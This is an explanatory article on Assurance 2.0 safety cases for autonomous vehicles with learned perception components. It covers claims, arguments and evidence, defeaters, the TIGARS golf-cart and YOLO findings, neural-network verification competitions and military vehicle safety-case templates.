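# Assurance 2.0 safety cases for autonomous vehicles and machine-learning components

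## Assurance cases, indefeasibility and why learned components are hard to justify

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. It is usually called a safety case when the property is safety. In the talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, Stroud (2026) quotes the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which requires the argument to be both convincing and sound. "Sound" is used in the logical sense, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are true.

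The practice owes much to British safety law. Until the mid-1970s, that law consisted of prescriptive rules, many of them written in response to past accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set a goal instead and left employers to show how they met it. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists road vehicle standards that now promote assurance cases, including ISO 26262 on the safety of vehicle electronics, UL 4600 on autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

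Testing alone cannot show that a safety-critical system is reliable enough. Robin Bloomfield, of the consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, explain why in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), using airliners as an example. Regulators tolerate roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without failure give about even odds of another n hours without failure, so the tests would have to run for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Airliners are still approved because engineers have other reasons to think that the design contains few serious faults. An assurance case sets out those reasons so that other people can challenge them.

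Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of writing assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing existing methods struggle with new kinds of system, including autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It aims to produce a case that no credible doubt could overturn. Most published work on vehicles and learned perception still consists of templates and partial cases, in which some claims do not yet have evidence.

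### A case for a camera that detects red lights

Take a self-driving car whose camera system must detect red traffic lights. (The example and its figures are invented.) Engineers can draw the case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, or CAE. As Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues explain in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), a claim is a statement about a property of the system, evidence is the material that justifies it, such as test results or design records, and an argument links the two. A study of real safety cases yielded five recurring fragments of argument, known as blocks, and Assurance 2.0 builds its arguments from these five. The camera case needs each of them once:

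- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. "The camera system reliably detects red lights" becomes: on the mapped streets of one city, by day and in dry weather, the system misses at most one in 1,000 of the red lights facing the car. A miss means no detection by the time the car is 40 metres from the stop line.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, here by type of signal: round lamps, arrows, and temporary signals at roadworks. A system that stays within one miss in 1,000 on each type does so on any mixture of them.
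- Evidence incorporation turns a document into a claim. The test report for round lamps supports the claim that the system processed 3,000 images, taken 40 metres from the line, and missed no red light.
- Calculation or proof derives a value. If the miss rate were one in 1,000, a clean run of 3,000 independent images would have a probability of 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. So the developers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate on images of this kind is lower.
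- Substitution carries a claim from one object to an equivalent one, in this case from images of this kind to the round red lamps that the car will meet on the road.

Each of these steps needs a side claim, which states why the subclaims or evidence support the claim above. For the decomposition, the side claim is that the city has no fourth type of signal, and a survey of the city's signals could serve as evidence for it. For the concretion, it is that 40 metres is enough room to brake. For the substitution, it is that the test images resemble the images the camera will capture in service, which is much harder to show.

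Logically, a side claim is another premise, which together with the subclaims implies the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. The common alternative is an inductive step, in which the subclaims only make the parent claim likely. They object that an inductive step either contains a fallacy or lacks a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. Some gaps are unavoidable early in a design. The 2020 paper suggests marking them with a dummy side claim, "something missing here", which has no evidence and so remains on the diagram as a reminder.

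Wording matters most at the bottom of the diagram, where evidence supports claims directly. Bloomfield and Rushby give a partial example, based on a kind of statistical testing used for nuclear systems, that starts with the claim "Passed N tests". Almost any system eventually passes N tests if failures along the way do not count, so they tighten the claim to N successive failure-free demands with no other failures. They also separate the claim about what was measured (no misses in 3,000 images) from the useful claim (few misses on the road), because a reviewer can accept the first and reject the second.

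Evidence must discriminate, too. A result that would look the same whether the claim was true or false carries no weight. One way to express this is a measure by the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if C is false. Suppose the miss rate is one in 10,000 if the claim is true and just above one in 1,000 if it is false. The probability of no misses in 3,000 images is then about 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which gives a weight of about 1.2 in base-ten logarithms. If the test images were near-copies of images the developers had used to build the detector, the detector would pass whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio would be close to one and the weight close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually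 ask for numbers at this point. They think asking the question informally already improves a case.

### Doubts and what becomes of them

To be accepted, a case must meet the indefeasibility criterion. Developers are entitled to believe the top claim when they have attended to every identified doubt and objection, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The idea comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with justified belief. *Understanding* (2026) maps the features of Assurance 2.0 onto Elgin's epistemological account of what it is to understand something.

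The criterion allows for uncertainty, and some doubts always remain. It also serves as a stopping rule, since work on the case can end once both conditions hold. The second condition is hard to establish because it covers doubts that nobody has listed. No tool can check it, and a judgement that it holds is only as reliable as the earlier search for doubts.

That search is for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater gives reason to think the claim is false, for example a recorded drive on which the camera missed five of 400 red lights. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim but leaves open whether it is true, for example the discovery that the test images came from the same streets as the training images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the same distinction. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating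 Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a related method, eliminative argumentation, that uses the terms differently. It adds a third term, "undermining", for doubts about the reliability of evidence, and reserves "undercutting" for flaws in an inference.

Once a defeater is raised against a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported until someone resolves the defeater. If the defeater proves correct, the claim normally remains unsupported, because a good objection to an argument need not show that its conclusion is false.

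Suppose a reviewer of the camera case suspects that the 3,000 test images show junctions that also appear in the training images. The developers compare locations and find no junction in both sets, which refutes the defeater. The defeater no longer affects the logic of the case, but it stays on record so that a later reviewer with the same concern can find the answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording defeaters in a standard form, treats a written rationale as especially important for dismissed defeaters, since reviewers need it to audit the dismissal.

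Another reviewer points out that a lorry could hide every signal at a junction for the whole approach. The developers cannot rule this out, but they find that it is rare and that the car slows down at any mapped junction where it has detected no signal. They therefore accept the defeater as a residual doubt, meaning one they have examined and consciously decided to live with. To accept it, they must show that the likelihood of having misjudged the doubt, combined with its worst consequence, falls below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults, with good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, although three could still occur. If nobody had thought of lorries, the danger at the junction would be the same, but the doubt would be unexamined and the case would fall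 short of the criterion without anyone knowing.

The reviewer's objection about low sun is harder to answer. Red signals wash out when the sun is behind them. In new tests under these conditions, the system misses 30 red lights in 1,000, which confirms the objection. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this defeater is sustained, and either the system or the argument has to change. The developers could retrain the detector, add a second sensor, or narrow the claim to hours when the sun is at least 15 degrees above the horizon. If they narrow the claim, the argument also needs a claim that the car recognises low sun and stops driving itself in time, because otherwise it could still be driving itself at sunset.

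The case is incomplete and its top claim has no support until the developers have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to cases for the most advanced AI models.

Bloomfield and Rushby judge confidence in a case in four ways. The first is logical soundness, which requires that the steps are deductive, every branch ends in evidence or an acknowledged assumption or doubt, and human assessors find each justification compelling. The second is probability, which they use only to grade sound cases. For example, if the developers have 95 per cent confidence in the claim for each of three types of signal and 99 per cent in the side claim that no other types exist, multiplying gives about 85 per cent for the parent claim, while the more cautious method of adding up the doubts gives 84. Bloomfield and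 Rushby think such figures mean little in themselves but are useful for comparing arguments. The third is dialectical examination, which means searching for defeaters and trying to answer them. The fourth is residual risk, which covers the remaining doubts both individually and in total, since ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool may be tolerable where a hundred would not be.

### What changes when the detector is learned

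Everything so far would apply to a detector that a programmer had written by hand, but in a modern vehicle the detector is far more likely to be a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, describes the usual procedure. Developers assemble training data, such as images with labelled boxes around the objects of interest, and an algorithm derives a model from them. During training they check performance on validation data, often a sample from the same pool. They then measure the finished model on independent test data. Adelard mostly assumes that learning stops before deployment. If it continued, the developers would have to show that every possible later change was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

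Recall and precision are two common measures of a detector's test performance. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If the test images contain 1,000 red lights and the detector reports 980, of which 950 are correct, its recall is 95 per cent and its precision is about 97 per cent. Poor recall can cause a car to drive through red lights, while poor precision can make it brake unnecessarily, for example when the detector mistakes a shop sign for a red light.

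Neither figure measures safety. Bloomfield and Rushby use nearly the same example, the percentage of objects that a vision system identifies correctly under test, to show the gap between a measurable property and the safety of an autonomous car. A central task of the case is to bridge that gap. A recall of 95 per cent may do little harm if the misses are scattered single frames, because the camera captures another frame a fraction of a second later, but if the misses cluster at one junction, the car may fail there every day.

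The 2024 paper on Assurance 2.0 equates justified confidence with near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. It mainly covers conventional systems such as flight controls and leaves machine learning to other work. A learned detector falls short of that understanding, starting with its requirements. Engineers of conventional software write down what the program must do and trace each requirement to code and tests. Nobody has a usable definition of a red traffic light in terms of pixels, so the training images stand in for one. If no image shows a red light reflected in a shop window, the developers have not specified whether the detector should treat the reflection as a red light.

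According to Stroud, learned components lack both complete requirements and a direct correspondence between design intent and behaviour. This affects the substitution steps in the diagram, which would normally connect a specification to its implementation, because there is no complete specification to connect. Bloomfield and colleagues found the same problem in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The available techniques need a well-defined, bounded specification, and perception is notoriously hard to specify.

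The component is also opaque. A reviewer can read ordinary code and ask what a given line is for, but a large neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, from which a reader can learn very little. Rushby, in an overview published by SRI, remarks that engineers have little insight into how learned components construct their model of the world, apart from having selected the training set. This removes much of the prior confidence that makes 115,000 years of testing unnecessary for airliners. It also weakens some familiar evidence, such as test coverage. For conventional code, a demanding measure of coverage can support the claim that the program contains no unintended functions. The code that runs a neural network has few branches, so a few tests can cover nearly all of it while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

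Assurance therefore has to rely on testing from the outside, which covers only a small part of the possible inputs. Rushby reports secondhand that in one set of driving scenarios, 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half took 5,287. Some researchers try to make each test cover more inputs by proving pointwise robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters the detector's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that this yields much confidence. Nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as a small change, and nobody can list in advance all the images that would need such a proof. An attacker can also change the detector's answer by covering a stop sign.

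Designers can rely less on the detector by adding guards, which are simpler components that check it at runtime and trigger a recovery action. There is disagreement about whether developers can assure a learned component directly. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose putting the effort into "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

Because requirements and inner workings can provide little evidence, the camera case depends heavily on the side claim that the test images resemble those the camera will capture on the road. The threat to that claim is distribution shift, a difference between the data used for training or testing and the inputs met in operation. Developers limit this shift by fixing an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. In the camera case, these are the mapped streets,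 daylight and dry weather added to the claim during concretion.

Inputs can still change inside an ODD, though. For example, the city might replace its signal bulbs with LEDs that flicker on camera. The car would still be on a mapped street on a dry afternoon, but none of the 3,000 test images would show the new lamps. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording assumptions about how representative the data are alongside the defeaters that depend on them, so that reviewers can reopen the question when the setting changes. Someone would also have to notice that the lamps had changed.

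## A generic self-driving car case: the TIGARS project

TIGARS was a British and Japanese research project on assuring the first generation of self-driving vehicles. Adelard led it, working with City University in London, the universities of Nagoya and Kanagawa, and the Japanese company Witz. Adelard's *TIGARS* page lists the Assuring Autonomy International Programme and Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure as funders. The acronym comes from the title of the project's main publication, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). The paper outlines an assurance case for a generic autonomous vehicle and examines several kinds of evidence that might support it.

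They used an early version of Assurance 2.0, which they called "Assurance2". It already had the five CAE blocks and both kinds of defeater, but it was less strict about reasoning. Engineers had to separate deductive steps from inductive ones, without having to eliminate the inductive ones. For weighing evidence, the project proposed trying a measure by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

[ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

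In the red-light example, the clean test run had a probability of 0.74 if the claim was true and 0.05 if it was false. The measure gives 0.87 for the claim and −0.87 for its negation. The project team liked this symmetry because it makes assessors consider the case against a claim as well as the case for it.

The project wrote up its findings as "gaps" in assurance. Each of them can also be read as a defeater in the vehicle case.

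### From the top claim to a learned sensor

The case begins with the claim that the system meets its key properties. That is too vague to test, so the first step is a concretion, which makes the claim precise. Developers must say whether "the system" means one vehicle or a whole transport service, decide which properties count, and list them as requirements. A slow vehicle on a closed site needs different functions and different rules for handing control back to a person than one that drives people along a motorway.

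The published outline omits most side claims for brevity, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that a real case would have to state and justify them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written a year later by much of the same team, states one such claim, that requirements can stand in for a property if they are well-defined, complete and valid. A vehicle could meet every listed requirement and still be dangerous if the list left out, say, children playing behind parked cars.

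Next, the case divides the claim by time. The vehicle must meet its requirements when it enters service and continue to meet them afterwards. The second branch covers whether someone will notice the need for a change, whether the agreed change is adequate, and whether engineers implement it correctly. The later defence templates develop this branch much further.

The branch about entry into service then divides the vehicle into components such as cameras, planning software and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Each component needs three claims: that its required behaviour is defined and valid, that it behaves that way at deployment, and that it will continue to. These claims don't mention safety because safety is a property of the whole vehicle, whereas a detector by itself can only be accurate, quick or available. The missing side claim would have to be that components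 with these properties, once connected, produce the behaviour the vehicle needs. Much of the difficulty of the case lies in supporting that claim, since components that each work alone can still conflict with one another.

The case then reduces what the learned sensor has to achieve by claiming that the sensor and a runtime guard together have the required property, rather than the sensor alone. This only works if engineers can describe a region of operation that is safe, still useful, and easier to assure than the sensor, and if the guard can detect the vehicle leaving that region in time to act.

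Finally, the outline splits the sensor into a platform (the hardware and software that run the network) and an algorithm (the trained network), then splits each by attributes such as functionality, performance, reliability, robustness, availability and security. A side claim would have to show that these attributes cover everything the rest of the vehicle needs from the sensor. Below this level there should be evidence from formal verification, code analysis and testing, along with claims that the evidence is trustworthy.

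The TIGARS project concluded that verification and testing methods for learned components were too immature to support claims about their behaviour, and that the lowest claims needed more research. The whole structure, from the top claim down to the sensor's attributes, therefore only illustrates what someone would have to establish, with no evidence supporting the lowest claims.

TIGARS collected evidence to find out what different methods could contribute to a safety case. It ran a code-checking tool on an object detector, tested a modified golf cart and retrained a neural network. In their 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues describe working down from the claims they wanted to support and up from the evidence they could get, and recording the gaps between the two.

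### Proofs that small changes do not matter

Pointwise robustness was the most heavily researched candidate for formal evidence about learned components. In symbols, a classifier f is robust at an image x if:

f(y) = f(x) for every y with d(x, y) ≤ η

Here d measures the distance between two images and η (eta) sets the size of the neighbourhood. Interest in the property grew after researchers found adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. A proof of robustness at x rules out every adversarial example inside that neighbourhood.

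One problem with d is that verification tools mostly calculate it by simple arithmetic on pixel values, which matches human vision badly. In an invented example, an image has 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and d is the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness. Brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves the image a distance of 2, and nobody would notice. Turning four pixels from full brightness to black also moves it a distance of 2, but those pixels could be a distant red light. A neighbourhood large enough to include the first change therefore includes the second, even though the detector should change its answer if the light disappears.

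A smaller η avoids this, but the proof then covers fewer images. If the developers of the red-light detector prove robustness at all 3,000 of their test images, they have shown that the detector gives the same answer for any image very close to one of those 3,000. To conclude anything about driving, they need a side claim that the images met on the road lie within those neighbourhoods. Nobody can list the road images in advance, so the side claim has no support, which undercuts the inference from the proof to the vehicle's behaviour.

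The project also doubted that pointwise robustness addresses a realistic attack, because it assumes an attacker who must alter an image without anyone noticing. A real attacker could just cover a stop sign. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that, for the safety of an autonomous system, they "fail to see the claim for which pointwise robustness can provide support". This seems right for claims about system robustness but slightly too harsh in general. A proof of pointwise robustness could support a narrow claim, such as that sensor noise below a known level never changes the model's answer on a given set of images. The developers would still have to show why the vehicle's safety case needs that claim.

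A specification that relates to driving would answer the defeater. The TIGARS team found one encouraging precedent in Reluplex, a verification tool whose developers proved properties of a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. This was possible because ACAS Xu already existed as conventional software, built around a large table that turns sensor measurements into manoeuvres, so engineers knew what the network should do. The team thought that some planning components in a car might be verified in a similar way, but suspected that vision systems might be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety.

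### What verification can do in 2026

The earliest robustness verifier that TIGARS reviewed handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, and a later one handled six layers with hundreds of neurons. Verifiers now compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and describes problems that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

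One of the 2026 problem sets uses a much reduced version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the family of object detectors that TIGARS used on its golf cart. This version, proposed by one of the competing teams, replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a far smaller network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A one-megapixel camera frame has about 370 times as many pixels. The property to prove is that, under any image change of bounded size, at least one predicted box still reports the same object with enough confidence. This property concerns missed objects, so proving it would not rule out false detections, such as a nonexistent pedestrian that makes the car brake. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making object detectors more resistant to attack, describes their formal verification as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

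Some problem sets in the competition come closer to the specifications TIGARS asked for, because they test physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. In one set, the camera moves in an indoor scene, and the verifier must show that the classifier still names the object correctly. The movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far less than a camera shakes on a moving car. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and requires a proof that covers all of them. Such a proof depends on a new side claim, that the generating network produces the variations that occur in use.

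A problem set on traffic signs shows how much such proofs can leave out. Its designers trained networks on German signs, and the most accurate one classified 96 per cent of German test images correctly. Its accuracy on signs of the same classes fell to 88 per cent for Belgian signs and 82 per cent for Chinese ones. The robustness problems for each network are built around three German images, so a complete set of successful proofs would provide no information about this drop in accuracy.

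Verifiers can also be wrong. Most use exact real numbers in their calculations, while the network runs on a computer that rounds, so a result very near a decision boundary can change with the software that runs the network. The 2026 organisers tightened their rules to address this. They also included problems with known answers to catch faulty tools, and they deducted 150 points for a wrong result, compared with the 10 awarded for a correct one. In an assurance case, such errors raise doubt about whether the evidence is trustworthy. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses part of this doubt with a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof, which rules out rounding errors in the certification step. The certifier works on fully connected classifiers, which are simpler networks than a detector like YOLO. The paper also points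 out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because its answer must change from one class to another somewhere, and an image at that boundary is not robust.

The proofs also take a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, one of the leading tools failed to finish on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts. The classifier with the best certified result labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and the tool could certify 66 per cent against very small changes. TIGARS's complaint about scale is therefore weaker for small classifiers, but it still applies to the detectors that vehicles use, and its complaint about specification is almost as strong as before.

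### Faults in the code around the network

A learned detector needs ordinary software to load images, multiply matrices and read the trained weights from a file. The TIGARS team examined this software with static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. They chose YOLO's publicly available source code, written in C and C++, because an early prototype of the golf cart's speed control used it. They ran the code through Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool often used for high-integrity software, and also checked it against the mandatory rules in MISRA, a set of coding guidelines.

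The tool reported several kinds of potential fault:

- Memory leaks, for example from files that the program opened and never closed. These can cause crashes or corrupt data.
- Many places where the program released memory without checking that it was valid to do so. The team thought this could load incorrect but plausible weights into the network.
- Possible divisions by zero in the training code, including in the calculation of the error that training tries to reduce.
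- Weak handling of files and memory buffers that an attacker could exploit.
- A conflict between two parts of the program that used the same stored image while displaying and processing live webcam video.

Plausible but slightly wrong weights are the hardest of these problems for an assurance case to address, because the network keeps producing boxes and labels. A crash is easier to notice, and the project suggested that the vehicle should detect when YOLO has stopped and enter a safe state. The code behind the video conflict came from a demonstration, and the team assumed only for the exercise that a vehicle might use it. If one did, a corrupted image could make the detector miss an object, mislabel it or report one that was not there. Tests that read stored images from a disk would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because it arises only with live video.

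These faults undermine an assumption developers easily make, that the program in the car computes the same function as the network they tested. The fixes are mostly conventional engineering. Developers can repair the code, rerun the analysis and check the weights after loading them. However, they cannot easily rank the faults by importance. An engineer can usually trace what happens after ordinary software reads beyond the end of an array, but in a neural network the stray value may alter nothing or may change a classification, depending on how sensitive the network is to it. The team's published list consists of potential faults whose effect on detection it had not yet established. It planned to walk through the code to see which functions they affected.

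The analysis also did not cover most machine-learning software. Much of that software is written in Python, where the same variable can hold a number and later a piece of text, which makes the flow of data hard to analyse in advance. In 2020 the team found almost no static analysis tools for Python beyond simple style and error checkers, and it recommended that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical code in a language that tools could verify. Even code without errors can run a badly trained network, so evidence from analysing the code can support claims about the platform but not about what the network has learned.

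### Tests in a simulator and on a golf cart

The project's demonstrator was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private property. It set its speed by combining YOLO's detections with distances from a stereo camera and a lidar. The second part of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports tests of the cart's control system in two artificial environments. One was ViViD, a fully virtual road. In the other, the real cart drove on rollers in a laboratory while testers placed printed panels of people and cars in front of it.

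Even on a powerful computer, the ViViD simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, so the delay grew as a test went on. The lidar simulation was so slow that the testers kept only the 30 degrees directly ahead of the cart, arguing that none of their test cases needed the rest. Timing also varied between runs, so the same test could give different results. This matters most after a software change, because if a test that used to pass now fails, the cause could be either the change or a difference in the simulator's timing.

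In the laboratory, YOLO often mistook the panel with the printed car for a bed, probably because of the blank white space around the picture. It also mistook a piece of equipment for a fridge. It recognised the car so rarely that the planned tests of following another vehicle were almost impossible. These errors mainly undermine the test and tell us little about how YOLO would perform with real cars on the road. The team proposed trimming the white space or printing a road behind the car. It also suggested removing "bed" from the detector's possible answers, since "car" was often the second-ranked answer. That is reasonable for a taxi that won't encounter beds, but the developers would then need to assure the altered detector.

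Other laboratory results showed problems with the cart itself. The estimated distance to a stationary object jumped from frame to frame, so the cart sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance. After a single brake command, it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, and nobody had documented this. The proposed fix was to brake only after several brake signals in a row. This would reduce unnecessary stops but delay necessary ones, so the safety case would need a claim that the delay was safe.

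The most serious result concerned the lidar, which was part of the cart's safety monitor and was meant to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, it sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. After the testers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the recorded data showed that the cart still stopped much later than it should have. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this is a rebutting defeater against the claim that the monitor covers the blind spot, at least in that room. The team had not found the cause when it published and called for further analysis.

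The low detection rate, the failure to accelerate after braking and the blind spot were the main problems found in the laboratory, and none of them had appeared in ViViD. The virtual tests concentrated on the control algorithm, and some of their assumptions about how the bought-in equipment behaved were wrong. A ViViD run without failures would have looked the same whether or not the lidar covered the blind spot, so it was not evidence of the lidar's coverage. It could still be good evidence about the control algorithm, provided the timing was sound.

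The laboratory also distorted the tests. Because the room was small, the testers reduced the cart's speeds and distance thresholds in proportion. This changed the timing of its responses and brought objects closer than the vision sensors were designed for, which made the distance readings vary widely. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that many of the issues they found had nothing to do with machine learning and undermined confidence in the test equipment, so even expected results were hard to trust. Developers would have to justify the simulator much as they justify the vehicle, with evidence about the quality of its software and the realism of its sensor data, and a reason why each adjustment leaves the result valid.

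### Old test results after retraining

Developers might respond to these problems by retraining the detector on better data. The TIGARS researchers studied the effects of retraining on a different kind of network, which classified computer communications as harmless or as attacks. They trained it on one portion of a large dataset, tested it on 170,603 examples, then retrained it with a second portion added and tested it again on the same examples. Accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but the retrained network misclassified 784 examples that it had previously classified correctly.

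That is less than half a per cent of the test set but nearly half of the roughly 1,700 remaining errors. The researchers called these "regression faults". They undercut any argument that a network's test results still hold after retraining because the retrained network is better on average. Testing again on the full set would reveal the new errors within it, but not those on other inputs.

For a vehicle, it also matters which errors are new. The golf cart's camera and lidar were meant to compensate for each other's failures. If the retrained detector missed a dark, unreflective obstacle that the old one recognised and the lidar tended to miss, the cart would have a new common-cause failure, even though its detector was better by every published figure. TIGARS did not test whether this happens in a vehicle, but reported that nothing it had observed ruled it out.

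## A military transport vehicle: requirements at deployment and after each update

A year after TIGARS, Adelard reused the top of its argument for military vehicles. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out argument templates they wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They had two uses in mind: a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. They ruled out marshes and minefields, and assumed that both systems would have only passive defences such as armour plating, which limits the conflict between safety and the mission. They called these use cases "rather modest" and said their modesty reflects how hard it is to justify the safety of systems that use machine learning.

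Adelard's templates supply the main claims, suggest evidence for each one and list likely defeaters, but they leave much of the thinking to the engineers of a particular vehicle. To find those defeaters, Adelard held two workshops in the summer of 2020, one on requirements and one on sensors and the monitors that check them. Staff from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl took part, along with outside experts on autonomous systems from the United States and Germany.

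The 2021 document contains no completed safety case. The transport vehicle is hypothetical, and the claims about it still need evidence, although the team collected published figures on how well object detectors perform. The team wrote that its next step was to apply the templates to a specific autonomous vehicle, but the closing discussion omits this step and lists other future work, such as templates for human interaction. It is unclear whether anyone has since applied the templates to a real vehicle.

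### Narrowing "acceptably safe"

The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which Bloomfield and colleagues define as meeting all its safety requirements well enough for duty holders, the people accountable for its risks in British defence, to sign it off. Much of the difficulty is then in getting the requirements right, so the case needs a claim that they capture all the behaviour that safety depends on, alongside the two TIGARS claims about meeting them at entry into service and afterwards. British defence safety cases often have three similar parts, so reviewers would find the structure familiar.

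To support the claim about the list, developers must show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A hypothetical requirement for the transport vehicle is "Stop at least three metres short of any person on the track ahead."

- Well-defined requirements are unambiguous, feasible and testable, among other qualities. This one gives a distance that testers can measure, but someone still has to define where the track ends.
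- A complete set covers the relevant law and policy and every hazard that the safety analysis has found. If the list contained only this requirement, it would omit the danger of a load sliding off on a slope.
- Requirements are valid if a vehicle that meets them poses a tolerable risk, which the developers have also reduced as low as reasonably practicable. If people often step onto the track from between parked lorries, three metres may be of little use without a speed limit.

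These tests overlap, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case needs all of them, because a list of requirements can be precise and still describe the wrong behaviour.

Validity depends on assumptions about people, for example that pedestrians always use the crossings, and on who is at risk. Defence risk assessments treat people involved with a system differently from bystanders, but this distinction is less clear when a vehicle has no driver. The team suggests counting those who deploy and maintain the vehicle as involved, because they work with it directly and can receive training. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, developers list every possible control and decide which ones they can justify leaving out. For example, they could leave out driving millions of miles to reduce uncertainty about the risk, because it would cost too much and take too long.

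Completeness depends on the hazard analysis, which has its own template. Developers must show that they used suitable risk criteria, methods and people, and that the analysis found all the relevant hazards, credible causes and potential controls. Removing the driver reduces the number of people exposed to some physical hazards, but it also removes a control, because nobody on board can brake if the software fails.

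Several defeaters for these claims concern what the analysis might have missed. One is that it is impossible to identify every hazardous event. The suggested response is to use simulation to look for accident sequences the experts have not thought of. Simulation can find more hazards, but only those the simulator can represent. The TIGARS simulator revealed none of the main problems that the golf cart showed in the laboratory.

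Similarly, a table can show that the vehicle complies with each standard on a list, but the developers also have to argue that the list is sufficient. In 2021 the team found few standards for autonomous systems, and most of those were unproven in practice.

### Training data as a specification

Developers apply the same three tests to each learned component. Most of the component's detailed requirements come from its training data, which Bloomfield and colleagues liken to a model in MATLAB, an engineering program that can generate code from a design.

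The comparison is limited because a design model determines what the generated code will do with any input, whereas a training set contains only examples and does not determine how the network will behave on other inputs. The team partly addresses this by also requiring the data to be representative of the conditions in which the vehicle will work. The data then count as complete if they cover each kind of hazard to which the component could contribute, even though they do not specify the right answer for every image.

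For a detector that finds people on the track, well-defined data would have correct and consistent labels. Each box would surround the whole person without a wide margin, and no blank image would be labelled "person". The data need not contain each kind of scene as often as it occurs in use. Developers may want extra images of rare events, such as someone lying on the ground, so the detector learns to recognise them. They can also tag these images with the relevant hazard and hide the tags from the network during training. A reviewer can then use the tags to trace the hazard to training images and tests, but the tags can't show that the detector will find every person lying on the ground.

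To check completeness, developers would work out each way the detector could contribute to an accident and make sure that the data or another part of the design addresses it. Legal duties such as privacy rules can interfere with this by limiting how long developers can store pictures of people, and developers would have to justify any exemption on safety grounds.

Validity requires a performance figure that testers can measure and that also means something in terms of risk. In an invented example, the vehicle meets someone on the track 1,000 times a year, and the duty holder will tolerate one missed person in 100 years. That allows one miss in 100,000 encounters. A detector with a recall of 95 per cent misses the person in one image out of 20. If the camera takes four images in time to stop and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all four is:

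0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or one in 160,000

This would be good enough, but if the misses all have the same cause, such as a camouflage jacket against a hedge, the chance could be close to one in 20. The developers therefore need a separate claim about how misses cluster. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting a clear threshold of acceptable performance, because no amount of testing can guarantee that a learned component always meets its requirement. They add that whoever sets the threshold needs to understand both machine learning and risk.

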